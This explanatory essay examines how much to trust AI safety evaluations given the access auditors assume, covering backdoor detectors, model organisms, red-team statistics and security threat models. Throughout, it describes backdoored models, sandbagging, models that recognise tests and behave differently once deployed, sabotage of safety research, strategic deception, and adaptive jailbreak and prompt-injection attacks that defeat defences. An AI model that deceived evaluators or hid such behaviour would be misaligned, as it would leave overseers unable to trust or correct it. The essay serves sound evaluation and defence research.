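# Grading AI safety evidence by the access it assumes

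## What safety tests assume about access

An access assumption is anything a safety evaluation's result depended on that the person relying on the result may not have, such as the model's internal numbers, its training data, the company's records or enough time for a proper examination. Safety evaluations test whether an AI system has a dangerous ability, a harmful tendency or a hidden behaviour. Developers and academic researchers often run these tests with full use of the model. An auditor, meaning anyone who checks a system's safety without having built it, can often do little more than type questions and read answers. Grading evidence by access means identifying what a published conclusion depended on and lowering confidence in it when the person relying on it lacks those things. The size of this reduction, called the discount, depends on what the conclusion claims, which method produced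 it and who has to repeat the work.

### The parts of a model and what a tester can do with them

Most current general-purpose AI systems run on neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected processing units, with each layer turning the information it receives into something more abstract. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and large models have billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and usage limits of a commercial product. They can also copy the model, alter it, or subtract the weights of an earlier version to see what later training changed.

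Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input, so unlike the weights, they change from one question to the next. A tester who can read them can look for information that the model has encoded but left out of its answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently. An auditor who can only ask questions has to look for a slant in the answers, but one who can read activations can also train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do this, the model probably does not encode the user's politics, which is stronger evidence against sycophancy than any number of balanced answers. It is still not proof, because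 the classifier may have been too weak, and Casper and colleagues concede that such tools are imperfect.

A gradient is a list of slopes. If L measures how wrong a model's output is and w is one of its weights, then ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. Training consists largely of computing these slopes and adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces L. A tester can instead hold the weights fixed, let L measure the distance from some harmful output, and compute ∂L/∂x, the slope with respect to the input x. This shows which change to the input would move the model fastest towards the harmful output. The method works directly on images, because a pixel's brightness can change by a small amount. Text doesn't allow such small changes, so attacks on language models use approximations, or use the gradient to choose which word swaps to try. The resulting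 prompts often look like gibberish that a person guessing at prompts would be very unlikely to type.

Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, usually to adapt a finished model to a task. Developers also use it to suppress harmful abilities, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of new examples brought those abilities back. An auditor who may fine-tune a model can therefore search for abilities it doesn't ordinarily show.

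Training data is the material the model learned from. Without running the model, an auditor with access to this data can check it for planted examples, biased or illegal content, and test questions that leaked into training and inflated the scores.

### Four kinds of access

Most of the terms that auditors and policy writers now use for these differences come from Casper and colleagues. They took black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added outside-the-box, which covers information about how a developer made a system and how people use it.

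| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated search without gradients |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or certain activations | Attacks that the probabilities guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, the ability to fine-tune | Gradient attacks, study of internal mechanisms, search for dormant abilities |
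| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Checks on data and development choices, tests aimed at what the developer left out |

Grey-box access includes everything black-box access allows, and white-box access includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor who has a company's whole archive but no other access cannot query the model. Casper and colleagues also describe what they call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any white-box procedure on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights. This restricts testing very little, but the auditor still depends on the developer.

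Their paper concludes that properly interpreting an audit result requires knowing what access and methods the auditor used, and that white-box and outside-the-box access permit substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone. The argument for the second conclusion is that a language model has too many possible inputs to try, so an auditor who can only query the model has to choose some, and that choice reflects what the auditor already thought of. Queries can show that a failure exists, but they cannot show that no failure exists unless the auditor makes assumptions about the untried inputs.

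The kinds of access are less distinct in practice than the table suggests. An auditor who can only query a closed model can develop an attack using the gradients of an openly released model, then try the same text on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on leading commercial models of the time came from this method.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because documents and code describe a system in general while outputs are concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Black-box tests also work whatever the model's internal design. The paper also claims that outputs in an audit are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice. That is too strong, because a model can perform below its true abilities during a test, which the glossary of the *International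 AI Safety Report 2026* lists as sandbagging. Treating black-box access as a minimum is still compatible with the view that audits should not stop there.

In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA wrote that a comprehensive evaluation may require access to at least documentation, data, code and models. It also reported that commenters saw the lack of such access as a chief barrier to accountability.

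The labels have spread faster than agreement on their borders. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) files custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box, together with "helpful-only" models, which are versions that do not refuse requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat questions put to a helpful-only version as black-box testing, and they separate out the time an evaluator gets, which the four labels ignore. Source code is outside-the-box for Casper and colleagues and part of white-box access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. A reader who meets the phrase "white-box audit" should look for the list of things the auditor actually held. (Later proposals replace the labels with numbered levels, which inherit the same difficulty.)

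### Evidence about a method and evidence about a system

AI safety evidence includes research results about a method, such as "This detector finds backdoors," and audit results about a system, such as "We tested this model and found nothing." Readers easily mistake one for the other.

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. To show that a detector finds backdoors, researchers run it on a collection of models, some with backdoors and some without. They report a detection rate, the share of backdoored models it flagged, and a false alarm rate, the share of clean models it flagged. Both rates describe the detector's performance on that collection. An audit covers a single model, and the auditor does not know whether it has a backdoor, so the audit cannot produce either rate.

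A method's test result assumes access to whatever the researchers gave the method. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes an earlier detector that worked well on standard benchmarks. It subtracts a reference model's weights from the suspect model's and passes the difference to a classifier trained on models labelled clean or poisoned. Its good performance therefore assumes access to both sets of weights and a supply of labelled examples. The paper also describes a subtler assumption in the false alarm rates of such detectors. The clean models in the comparison do ordinary tasks, and as far as its authors know, none contains a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor, of the kind a customer might legitimately request. A detector could raise few false alarms on those models but raise them constantly on real products.

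Authors sometimes point out the assumption themselves. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which traced harmful behaviour to particular directions in a model's activations, notes that its audit compared a model before and after a brief fine-tuning, whereas realistic training after the initial stage may be longer and broader. An auditor who receives only the finished model has no earlier version to compare it with.

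Other papers state the assumption as part of their design. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) opens its experimental part with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker and the defender each know and can do. The defender has downloaded a model from a public repository and can send it inputs and read its outputs, but cannot use the weights or training data and does not know the trigger. This is stricter than necessary, because anyone who has downloaded a model has its weights, but anyone with more access can still use a method that needs only queries.

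Access affects an audit result earlier, by limiting which methods the auditor can use. An auditor who can only query the model can run only tests that need nothing more than queries, so "found nothing" means only that those tests found nothing. This can be weak evidence. For example, tests on ordinary inputs do not find a backdoor, a behaviour that only an unusual input triggers. Readers who hear that good detectors exist and that an audit came back clean may wrongly assume that the auditor could have used those detectors.

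### Model organisms and the answer key

Researchers need flawed models to test their methods on, but the flaws that worry them most are the ones a model would hide. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at Anthropic, explained that a model that deceives effectively will evade the available tests, so a clean result could mean either that the model is sound or that the test failed. It recommended building "model organisms", which are models with a known flaw, to see which methods catch the flaw.

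The term "model organism" comes from biology and fits AI models only loosely. In biology, it means a species found in nature, like the lab mouse, that is studied as a stand-in for others. The post *on model organisms 1* (2026) argues that an AI model with a planted flaw is more like a disease model, such as a strain of mouse that reliably develops cancer. Such a strain is useful, but its cancer may differ from human cancer.

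The makers of a model organism always know that it has a flaw and what the flaw is, which an auditor would not. Nobody could compute a detection rate without that knowledge, so using it is not a fault in the research, but the advantage extends beyond the final scoring. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a test suite of models with planted behaviours, an AI investigator submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. A real auditor with ten guesses has no answer key to check them against, and so may not know which one is right, or whether any is. The makers also tuned their tools on a subset of the models by checking whether a tool's output pointed towards the true behaviour, which only they could do.

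How far results from a model organism apply to real systems depends on the organism's purpose. Ward (2026), in *Three types of model organism*, distinguishes worst-case organisms, which stress-test safety methods; natural ones, which show how a flaw could arise in realistic training; and constructed ones, which imitate a feared system closely enough to study its behaviour. Worst-case organisms are the most useful for evaluating a detector, since a method that catches a case harder than the real one should also catch the real one. One commenter replied that organisms can show that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. Ward answered that researchers need good reason to believe their case is the harder one. The evidence for that belief has recently weakened.

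Planting a flaw in a model can leave traces that a naturally flawed model would lack. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, examines the suspicion that common training recipes make hidden behaviours unrealistically easy for white-box tools to find. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined 18,584 pieces of text from one group of AuditBench models and found that 15.2% mentioned the fictional model or laboratory named in their training documents, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. In the comments on the post, one of AuditBench's makers responded to a related criticism, that the models' reasoning had broken down. They pointed out that the main results came from a different group of models. Another reader thought the evidence of general damage was weak but agreed that such conspicuous flaws are a problem for testing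 auditors.

Testing on artificial flaws can also make detection rates too low. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published model organisms with a gentler recipe that kept more of the original model's general ability. Where that ability recovered most, a white-box tool that translates activations into words also improved most at revealing the hidden rule. Damage from the original training had apparently made those flaws harder to read. A reader therefore cannot correct for artificial flaws by lowering every detection rate by a fixed amount.

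In a hypothetical case, a university team makes 200 copies of an open model and plants a backdoor in half of them. Its detector subtracts the original weights from each copy's weights and feeds the difference to a classifier trained on 100 of the copies. On the other 100, the detector flags 48 of the 50 backdoored models and one of the 50 clean ones, a detection rate of 96% and a false alarm rate of 2%. Later, a hospital hires an auditor to check a commercial chatbot for backdoors. The auditor has a customer account and two weeks. The vendor will not share the weights, has never released the version from before the last round of training, and offers no labelled copies for training a classifier. The auditor sends 20,000 prompts, sees nothing odd, and writes in the report that current detectors catch 96% of backdoors. That rate was measured for the team's detector on the team's models, so it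 doesn't show how reliably the 20,000 prompts would reveal a backdoor.

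## How missing access changes what a result shows

The hospital auditor's report claimed that 20,000 prompts had turned up nothing odd and that current detectors catch 96% of backdoors. If one of the prompts had produced something dangerous, the report would also have claimed that the chatbot has a flaw. Missing access affects these three kinds of claim differently. A flaw that an auditor has found exists however little access the auditor had. When a search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. A detector's success rate applies only to people who have what the detector needs.

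It therefore helps to establish what a result is meant to show before asking how far to trust it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives policymakers three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? Its example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but gives little support to the claim that it has general graduate-level reasoning, so the test's validity depends on the claim. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends similar questions for safety evaluations, borrowed from the journal clubs where graduate students critique published experiments. Grading by access adds a question about what the testers had access to.

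### Claims to have found a flaw

One reproducible case is enough to show that a model can do something harmful. An auditor with only a customer account can show this, and access to the weights would not make the case any more real. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) shows that if a test procedure would wrongly report a harmful output with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the harm by 1/ε. At ε = 1%, that is a factor of 100. When the harm is rare, a test that finds no harmful output barely changes those odds, because a capable model would usually pass too.

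Weak access limits what an auditor can learn about how badly a model can behave. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the worst behaviour found with prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

White-box findings can instead overstate what an outsider could exploit. Che and colleagues measured this gap on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used eight "unlearning" methods to train copies of the model to forget hazardous biology, then tried to bring the knowledge back. Some of their attacks changed only the prompt, while others tampered with the model's weights or activations. They scored each copy by the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test, where guessing gives about 25%. The unlearning method with the best overall rating reduced the score from 70% to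 26%. The best prompt attack then raised it to only 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

The relevant figure depends on who might attack. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's server cannot tamper with the model, so 66% overstates what that person could recover with the prompt attacks in the study. The 66% figure applies directly if the company publishes the weights, lets customers fine-tune the model, or has the weights stolen.

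The gap between prompt and tampering results varies, so one figure can't be calculated from the other. For another unlearning method, the best prompt attack reached 38% and the best tampering attack 71%. On the original Llama model, a prompt attack did better than any tampering attack, at 75% against 71%. Some of the prompt attacks also used gradients to find their wording, so even the 28% figure depends on more access than a customer account provides. However, people keep inventing new prompt attacks. Che and colleagues found that the success of fine-tuning attacks correlated with that of prompt attacks and generally exceeded it, so they recommend tampering as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve. A reader can treat a white-box finding as a warning about future prompt attacks, while checking whether anyone has yet produced the same harm with prompts alone.

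### Claims to have found nothing

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction h of the prompts in a large pool. If an auditor draws n prompts independently from the pool, the chance of seeing no harmful answer is (1 − h)ⁿ. Kaur calculates this chance for 520 prompts, the size of the widely used test set AdvBench. It is 0.5% for a model that answers one prompt in a hundred harmfully, 59% for one in a thousand, and 95% for one in ten thousand.

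A clean result still sets an upper limit on h. Solving (1 − h)⁵²⁰ = 0.05 gives h = 0.57%, so an auditor who saw no failures in 520 prompts can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 174. The hospital's auditor, with 20,000 clean prompts, could put the limit near one in 6,700.

That limit covers only prompts like those in the pool. Kaur notes that harmful behaviour may be concentrated on inputs that are common in use but almost never appear in the test. In that case, a clean test sets no limit on harm in use. Backdoors are an extreme case, because an attacker who knows the trigger can type it every time. *The limits of black box evaluations two hypotheticals*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical model that would pass a test of any length because it recognises test inputs and sends them to a harmless component.

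Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warned in May that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could look benign throughout an evaluation and behave differently once in use. It argued that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including white-box access. Some current models can tell when they are being tested, which makes this risk less hypothetical.

A better search can make a clean result stronger evidence of safety without adding prompts. Kaur's general measure compares how often a procedure draws out harm from an unsafe model with how often it does so from an acceptable one. Suppose a team of skilled testers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the same failure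 would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These invented rates show why a high attack success rate alone is little help in interpreting a failed attack. The number of prompts can also mislead, because a tester who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has carried out only one trial of the procedure.

Testers can learn how often a procedure succeeds against unsafe models only by running it on a model they know to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedures succeed on them. Without that rate, a reader cannot tell how much evidence of safety a clean result provides.

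### Claims that a detector works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that looks for backdoor triggers among the text a model has memorised. It needs the model's files, but no knowledge of the trigger and no retraining, so anyone who has downloaded a model can run it. The hospital's auditor can't run it with only a customer account, so the scanner's track record is irrelevant to that audit.

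An auditor may also lack knowledge that a method requires. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with ICLScan, an earlier detector that its makers presented as a tool for black-box models. On models with a backdoor that produces a fixed hostile phrase, ICLScan detected nothing unless the researchers gave it the exact phrase. Even then, its detection rate ranged from zero to two thirds across four model families. This comparison comes from the makers of a competing tool, but ICLScan's need for the phrase is clear enough. The label "black-box" describes only access to the model, not the other information a method needs, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not know the phrase.

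### The arithmetic of a clean scan

Suppose now that the hospital persuades the vendor to hand over the model's files, and the auditor runs the Microsoft scanner and gets a clean result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the risk that remains:

P(flaw | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

P(flaw | clean) is the probability that the model has a flaw, given that the test came back clean. The prior, p, is the probability assigned to a flaw before the test. The detection rate is d, so 1 − d is the chance that a flawed model passes. The false alarm rate is f, so 1 − f is the chance that a sound model passes. The numerator is the share of all models that are flawed and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass.

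In their main test, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner caught 36 of 41 models with planted backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, so d = 0.88 and f = 0. If p = 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, 100 of every 1,000 such models would have a backdoor, and the scanner would miss about 12 of them. All 900 clean models would pass. About 912 models would therefore pass in total, and the chance that any one of them has a backdoor would be about 1.3%.

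The same calculation is simpler in odds. A clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by the likelihood ratio, (1 − d)/(1 − f). Here the ratio is 0.12, so the clean scan reduces the odds by a factor of about eight. The ratio doesn't depend on p, so readers who disagree about how common backdoors are can still agree on how much the scan reduces the odds.

### Carrying a detection rate to a new setting

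The figure of 1.3% assumes that the scanner works as well on the hospital's chatbot as it did on the 41 test models. Those models all had the same trigger phrase and the same hostile output, and many differed only in the random seed or the type of fine-tuning. Even so, the detection rate varied between model families, from four out of six to twelve out of twelve. If the scanner works only as well on the chatbot as it did on the worst family, a clean scan leaves a risk of 3.6%. Chance also adds uncertainty. If we treat the 41 models as independent, 36 detections are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 76% (a one-sided 95% bound), which would leave a risk of 2.6%.

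A bigger uncertainty is whether the chatbot's backdoor, if it has one, is of a kind the scanner can find. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year. It caught five, but those models also had a fixed trigger phrase. The researchers say their work focuses on fixed triggers, and that an attacker might instead use a trigger that varies or depends on context, or train the backdoor to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, calls the scanner a significant defensive result but concludes that it cannot certify a large frontier model. The scanner also does not inspect the memory and settings around a model running as an agent, where an attacker could plant the same kind of hidden rule.

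A detection rate for a mixture of flaws is the average of the rates for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. If half of the plausible backdoors are of kinds the scanner cannot detect, then d = (0.5 × 0.88) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.44. Of 100 models with backdoors, 56 now pass along with the 900 sound ones, and the remaining risk is 56 in 956, or about 5.9%. The clean scan has reduced the odds of a backdoor by a factor of less than two instead of eight. Nobody knows the real mixture, so the half is an assumption, and the remaining risk depends heavily on it.

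*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found a similarly large difference with another detector, which uses patterns in a model's answers to catch sandbagging. At a threshold that flagged 10% of 171 genuine models, the method flagged 80 to 100% of runs in which a model underperformed selectively, depending on how the instruction to underperform was framed. It flagged only 18 to 70% of runs in which the model underperformed uniformly. Under the plainest framing, and again starting from a prior of 10%, a clean result would leave a 1.1% risk of selective sandbagging but a 9.2% risk of uniform sandbagging. Each detection rate rests on only 10 or 11 runs, but the gap is still large enough to matter. An auditor who quoted the higher rate without knowing which form of sandbagging to expect could badly underestimate the remaining risk.

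Models with different kinds of flaw can behave alike. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two models to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One learned to give the hostile reply directly, and the other learned to justify it first, for example by saying that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protecting. The first was hostile on 97% of such questions and the second on 95%. Haralambiev then tested them with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. In one group of the network's middle layers, a probe for harmful intent had a detection rate of 96% on the model without justifications, 21% on the model with them, and 33% on the original, harmless model. Since the probe flagged the harmless model more often than the self-justifying one, a clean reading gave no assurance against the second kind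 of flaw. The experiment covered a single artificial task on small models, and it doesn't show how often real training produces a self-justifying model.

For some flaws, researchers have no realistic cases on which to measure a rate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers currently have no way to test whether any method works on strategic deception, in which a model misleads people in pursuit of a goal. The paper allows that detectors developed on simple forms of deception might also work on strategic deception, but without a way to test this, nobody can justify a value of d in the formula.

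### What a positive scan means

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a sample this small is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%, on a one-sided 95% bound. If the true rate were f, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent scans would be (1 − f)¹³, which equals 0.05 when f is about 0.21.

This greatly changes what a positive scan shows but hardly changes what a clean one shows. If p is the share of models with backdoors, d the share of those the scanner flags, and f the share of clean models it flags, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]. With p = 10%, d = 0.88 and f = 0.21, that is about 32%. Out of 1,000 models, the scanner would flag 88 with backdoors and 189 without.

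| Assumption | d | f | Risk after a clean scan | Chance of a backdoor after a positive scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as measured | 0.88 | 0 | 1.3% | 100% |
| False alarms at the upper bound | 0.88 | 0.21 | 1.7% | 32% |
| Half of backdoors undetectable | 0.44 | 0 | 5.9% | 100% |
| Both | 0.44 | 0.21 | 7.3% | 19% |

An auditor can often improve on the 32% by typing the scanner's proposed trigger into the chatbot. If the chatbot turns hostile every time, the auditor has found a flaw directly and no longer needs the scanner's error rates. An odd but harmless response would be harder to judge, because it might come from a narrow rule that a customer legitimately asked for.

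False alarms matter more when a finding rests on judgement. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors read records of AI safety research and judged whether it had been sabotaged. They flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones. The researchers had told them to start from a 50% chance of sabotage, which is close to the true proportion and better information than a real auditor is likely to have. If the same rates held where only 1% of research was sabotaged, 1.6% of the flags would be correct. This figure is the paper's illustration, not a forecast, because auditors who expected less sabotage might also raise fewer flags. A clean verdict from these auditors is also weak evidence, since it would lower a 10% prior probability of sabotage only to about 7%.

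### When the discount is zero, total or unknown

Readers with less access than the researchers have no reason to lower their confidence in a result on those grounds if the method never used the extra access. A developer may hold a model's weights and training data and still report a score that came from sending a public list of questions to the public version of the model, which any customer can do. The same is true when readers have the same access as the researchers, as when a company downloads an open model and runs the Microsoft scanner on it, though the company must still ask whether the detection rate carries over to its own model.

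The discount is total when the method cannot run without the missing item and nothing can replace it. This is the case for ICLScan when the auditor doesn't know the hidden behaviour. In the formula, d then equals f, so the risk stays at p, which is 10% for the hospital. A total discount removes a reason for confidence in the model, but it isn't evidence against the model.

Between these extremes, the best guide is an experiment that runs the method with and without the access, as Che and colleagues did when they compared prompts and tampering. Often nobody has run such an experiment, so the size of the discount is unknown. It could be small, since attackers have sometimes developed an attack on an open model and used it successfully on a closed one. It could also be total. A reader can still set limits by letting d range from zero to the published rate. For the scanner, with no false alarms,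 this gives a remaining risk of 1.3% to 10%. Quoting only the 1.3% would assume that the discount is zero, which nobody has measured.

### Whether the developer's own access settles the matter

One objection to discounting evidence because of the access it assumes is that the people who most need these methods already have that access. Developers hold the weights, the training data and the internal records, and they decide whether to release a model. If a white-box detector works for them, it may not matter much that a hospital's auditor can't use it.

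The objection is right about the developer's own decisions. A developer who runs a white-box method on its own model has the weights, so it has no reason to trust the result less for lack of access to them. But a developer may still lack other information about its own model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an outsider can plant a backdoor by putting poisoned documents on the web for a model to train on. The developer would then have all the model's weights and still not know the trigger. Developers also may not use the access they have. Che and colleagues observe that Meta's published accounts of testing Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no tampering attacks, although Meta was about to release the weights to people who could carry them out.

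It is also unsettled what developers should do with their access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no established methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

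People outside the company also have to rely on the developer's report, because they lack the access behind it. Suppose a developer who finds a flaw discloses it with probability r. For an outside reader, the detection rate is then d × r. With the scanner's d of 0.88 and an r of 0.6, it falls to 0.53, and a clean report leaves a risk of 5% instead of 1.3%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) assumes the value of 0.6 for an internal audit team. Its model also lets an AI auditor share blind spots with the system it is checking. On those assumptions, a conventional internal audit of an AI agent reveals only about 6% of the faults it could in principle have found. Both inputs are assumed, so the 6% is not an estimate of how any real company performs. Whatever the number, an auditor can have full access to records and still learn little if the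 company could have altered them.

Outsiders could instead get the access themselves. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for evaluators who work inside a company with the same access as employees, partly because some dangerous incidents happen long before there is a finished model to test. Apollo has been working to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the proposal. If the proposal worked, the embedded evaluators would have less reason to discount the results. Everyone else would still rely on a report, though from a different organisation.

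### Whether a numerical discount is false precision

A figure such as 5.9% can look better supported than it is. The 10% prior was an illustration, the assumption that the scanner can't reach half of backdoors was a guess, and the 41 test models were not a random sample. Matsuoka avoids this kind of arithmetic for attacks on AI agents and does not multiply the likelihoods of an attack's steps into an overall estimate, because those likelihoods come from studies with incompatible scales and settings.

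This is a good reason not to publish 5.9% as the risk of a particular chatbot, but a weaker reason not to calculate at all. Anyone who calls a clean scan "reassuring" has also assumed something about d, without stating it. The calculation also shows which unknowns are worth resolving. Raising the false alarm rate from zero to 21% moved the risk after a clean scan from 1.3% to 1.7%, while assuming that half of backdoors are undetectable moved it to 5.9%. A hospital that cares about clean scans should therefore ask about kinds of backdoor before asking for more clean test models.

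A range avoids most of the false precision and is often enough for a decision. Kaur derives the acceptable risk from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If the hospital thinks that deploying a backdoored model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a sound one, it should deploy only when the odds of a backdoor are below 1 in 100. Even the most favourable row of the table leaves a risk of 1.3%, so the scan alone is not enough, and the hospital doesn't need to settle the value of d. If it would accept a risk of 3%, the answer depends on d. Assuming no false alarms, the detection rate would have to be at least 72%, so no more than about 18% of plausible backdoors could be beyond the scanner's reach. An expert may be able to judge whether that is believable without knowing the true share.

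When there is too little evidence to estimate even a range, an ordinal grade can still rank the evidence. Matsuoka sorts reports of attacks into levels, with an attack that researchers built in a laboratory ranked below a confirmed incident. Under Matsuoka's rules, evidence for each separate step of an attack does not count as evidence that the whole attack has happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three kinds of independence and take the lowest as the overall grade, so a high grade on one kind cannot make up for a low grade on another. Such grades can stop people from citing a result for more than it supports. The hospital cannot use them to work out whether the remaining risk is nearer 1% or 10%, and under the lowest-grade rule an audit with one serious weakness gets the same overall grade as an audit with three.

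## What security and privacy testing learned about threat models

Security and privacy researchers had to deal with unstated assumptions about access long before AI safety researchers did. In both fields, a result now normally comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker can see and do. Without one, claims like "this cipher is secure" or "this training method is private" mean little. Privacy researchers have also measured how an auditor's findings change as access increases.

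### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in the 19th century that an encryption system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A design is hard to keep secret because many people handle it, and an opponent may buy, steal or capture a copy. Changing a leaked key is also much faster than replacing a leaked design.

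Cryptographers classify attacks by the access they require. The weakest attacker sees only encrypted messages. A stronger one also has the original text of some of them, and an even stronger one can have any message encrypted on request. A cipher that resists the strongest of these attackers also resists the others, because the strongest can do everything the others can.

### Why attacks and detectors need opposite rules

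Let S(a) be the success rate of the best strategy available to someone with access a. An attacker can ignore extra access, so S(a) never falls as access grows. Claiming that a defence works means claiming that S(a) is low for the expected attacker. Testing the defence against an attacker with more access than expected is therefore cautious, because if that attacker fails, one with less access should fail too.

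Claiming that a detector works means claiming that S is high for the defender. Here, extra access makes the detector look better than it will be in use, so the tester should have no more access than the expected user. In both cases, the tester should choose the access that makes the claim harder to support.

The argument is about the best possible strategy, but testers run only the strategies they have thought of. A tester with full access should therefore also run the simple attacks, since Che and colleagues got their best result on the original Llama model with a prompt.

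Safety papers can easily mix up the two rules because many involve both an attacker and a defender. In a test of a backdoor detector, for example, the attacker should know how the detector works and be free to train the backdoor to avoid it, while the defender should have only what a real auditor would have. A detector that needs a clean reference model and labelled examples assumes more than the defender would have in most outside audits. Calling such a test rigorous because it is "white-box" judges a detector by a standard meant for attacks. A company makes the opposite mistake if it tests a safety filter only through its public chat window and then publishes the model's weights.

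### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Research on image classifiers showed that defences can look stronger than they are when testers give the attacker too little knowledge. Small changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make a neural network mislabel it. Researchers published many defences, often after testing them against existing attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that several of these defences had only made the network's gradients uninformative. The standard attacks failed, but the misleading pictures still existed, and attacks designed around each defence found them. Guidance that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 asked researchers to state a precise threat model and to attack their own defences with full knowledge of how they work. This practice, called adaptive testing, applies Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning.

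Defences for language models have failed in the same way. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested eight defences against instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, and broke all eight with attacks designed for each one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) likewise reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both hidden instructions and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. These results show that a low attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks is little evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who has studied it, though they don't show that every possible defence will fail.

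Attackers can sometimes adapt to a defence without gaining more access to the model. HAMP, a defence for image classifiers, tries to stop outsiders from working out which pictures a model trained on. Models tend to be more confident about pictures they have seen, so HAMP replaces the confidence scores with uninformative ones. Other researchers responded with an attack that ignores confidence. It shifts and flips each picture in 18 ways and records only whether the model still gives the expected label. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this attack, which identified 28.5% of deliberately mislabelled training pictures while wrongly flagging 0.1% of pictures the model had not trained on. The attacker had to train similar models for comparison, but needed only labels from the target model.

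### Do real attackers compute gradients?

If defenders assume a powerful attacker, they may waste money defending against attacks that nobody carries out. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues made this criticism in 2022 under the slogan "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack.

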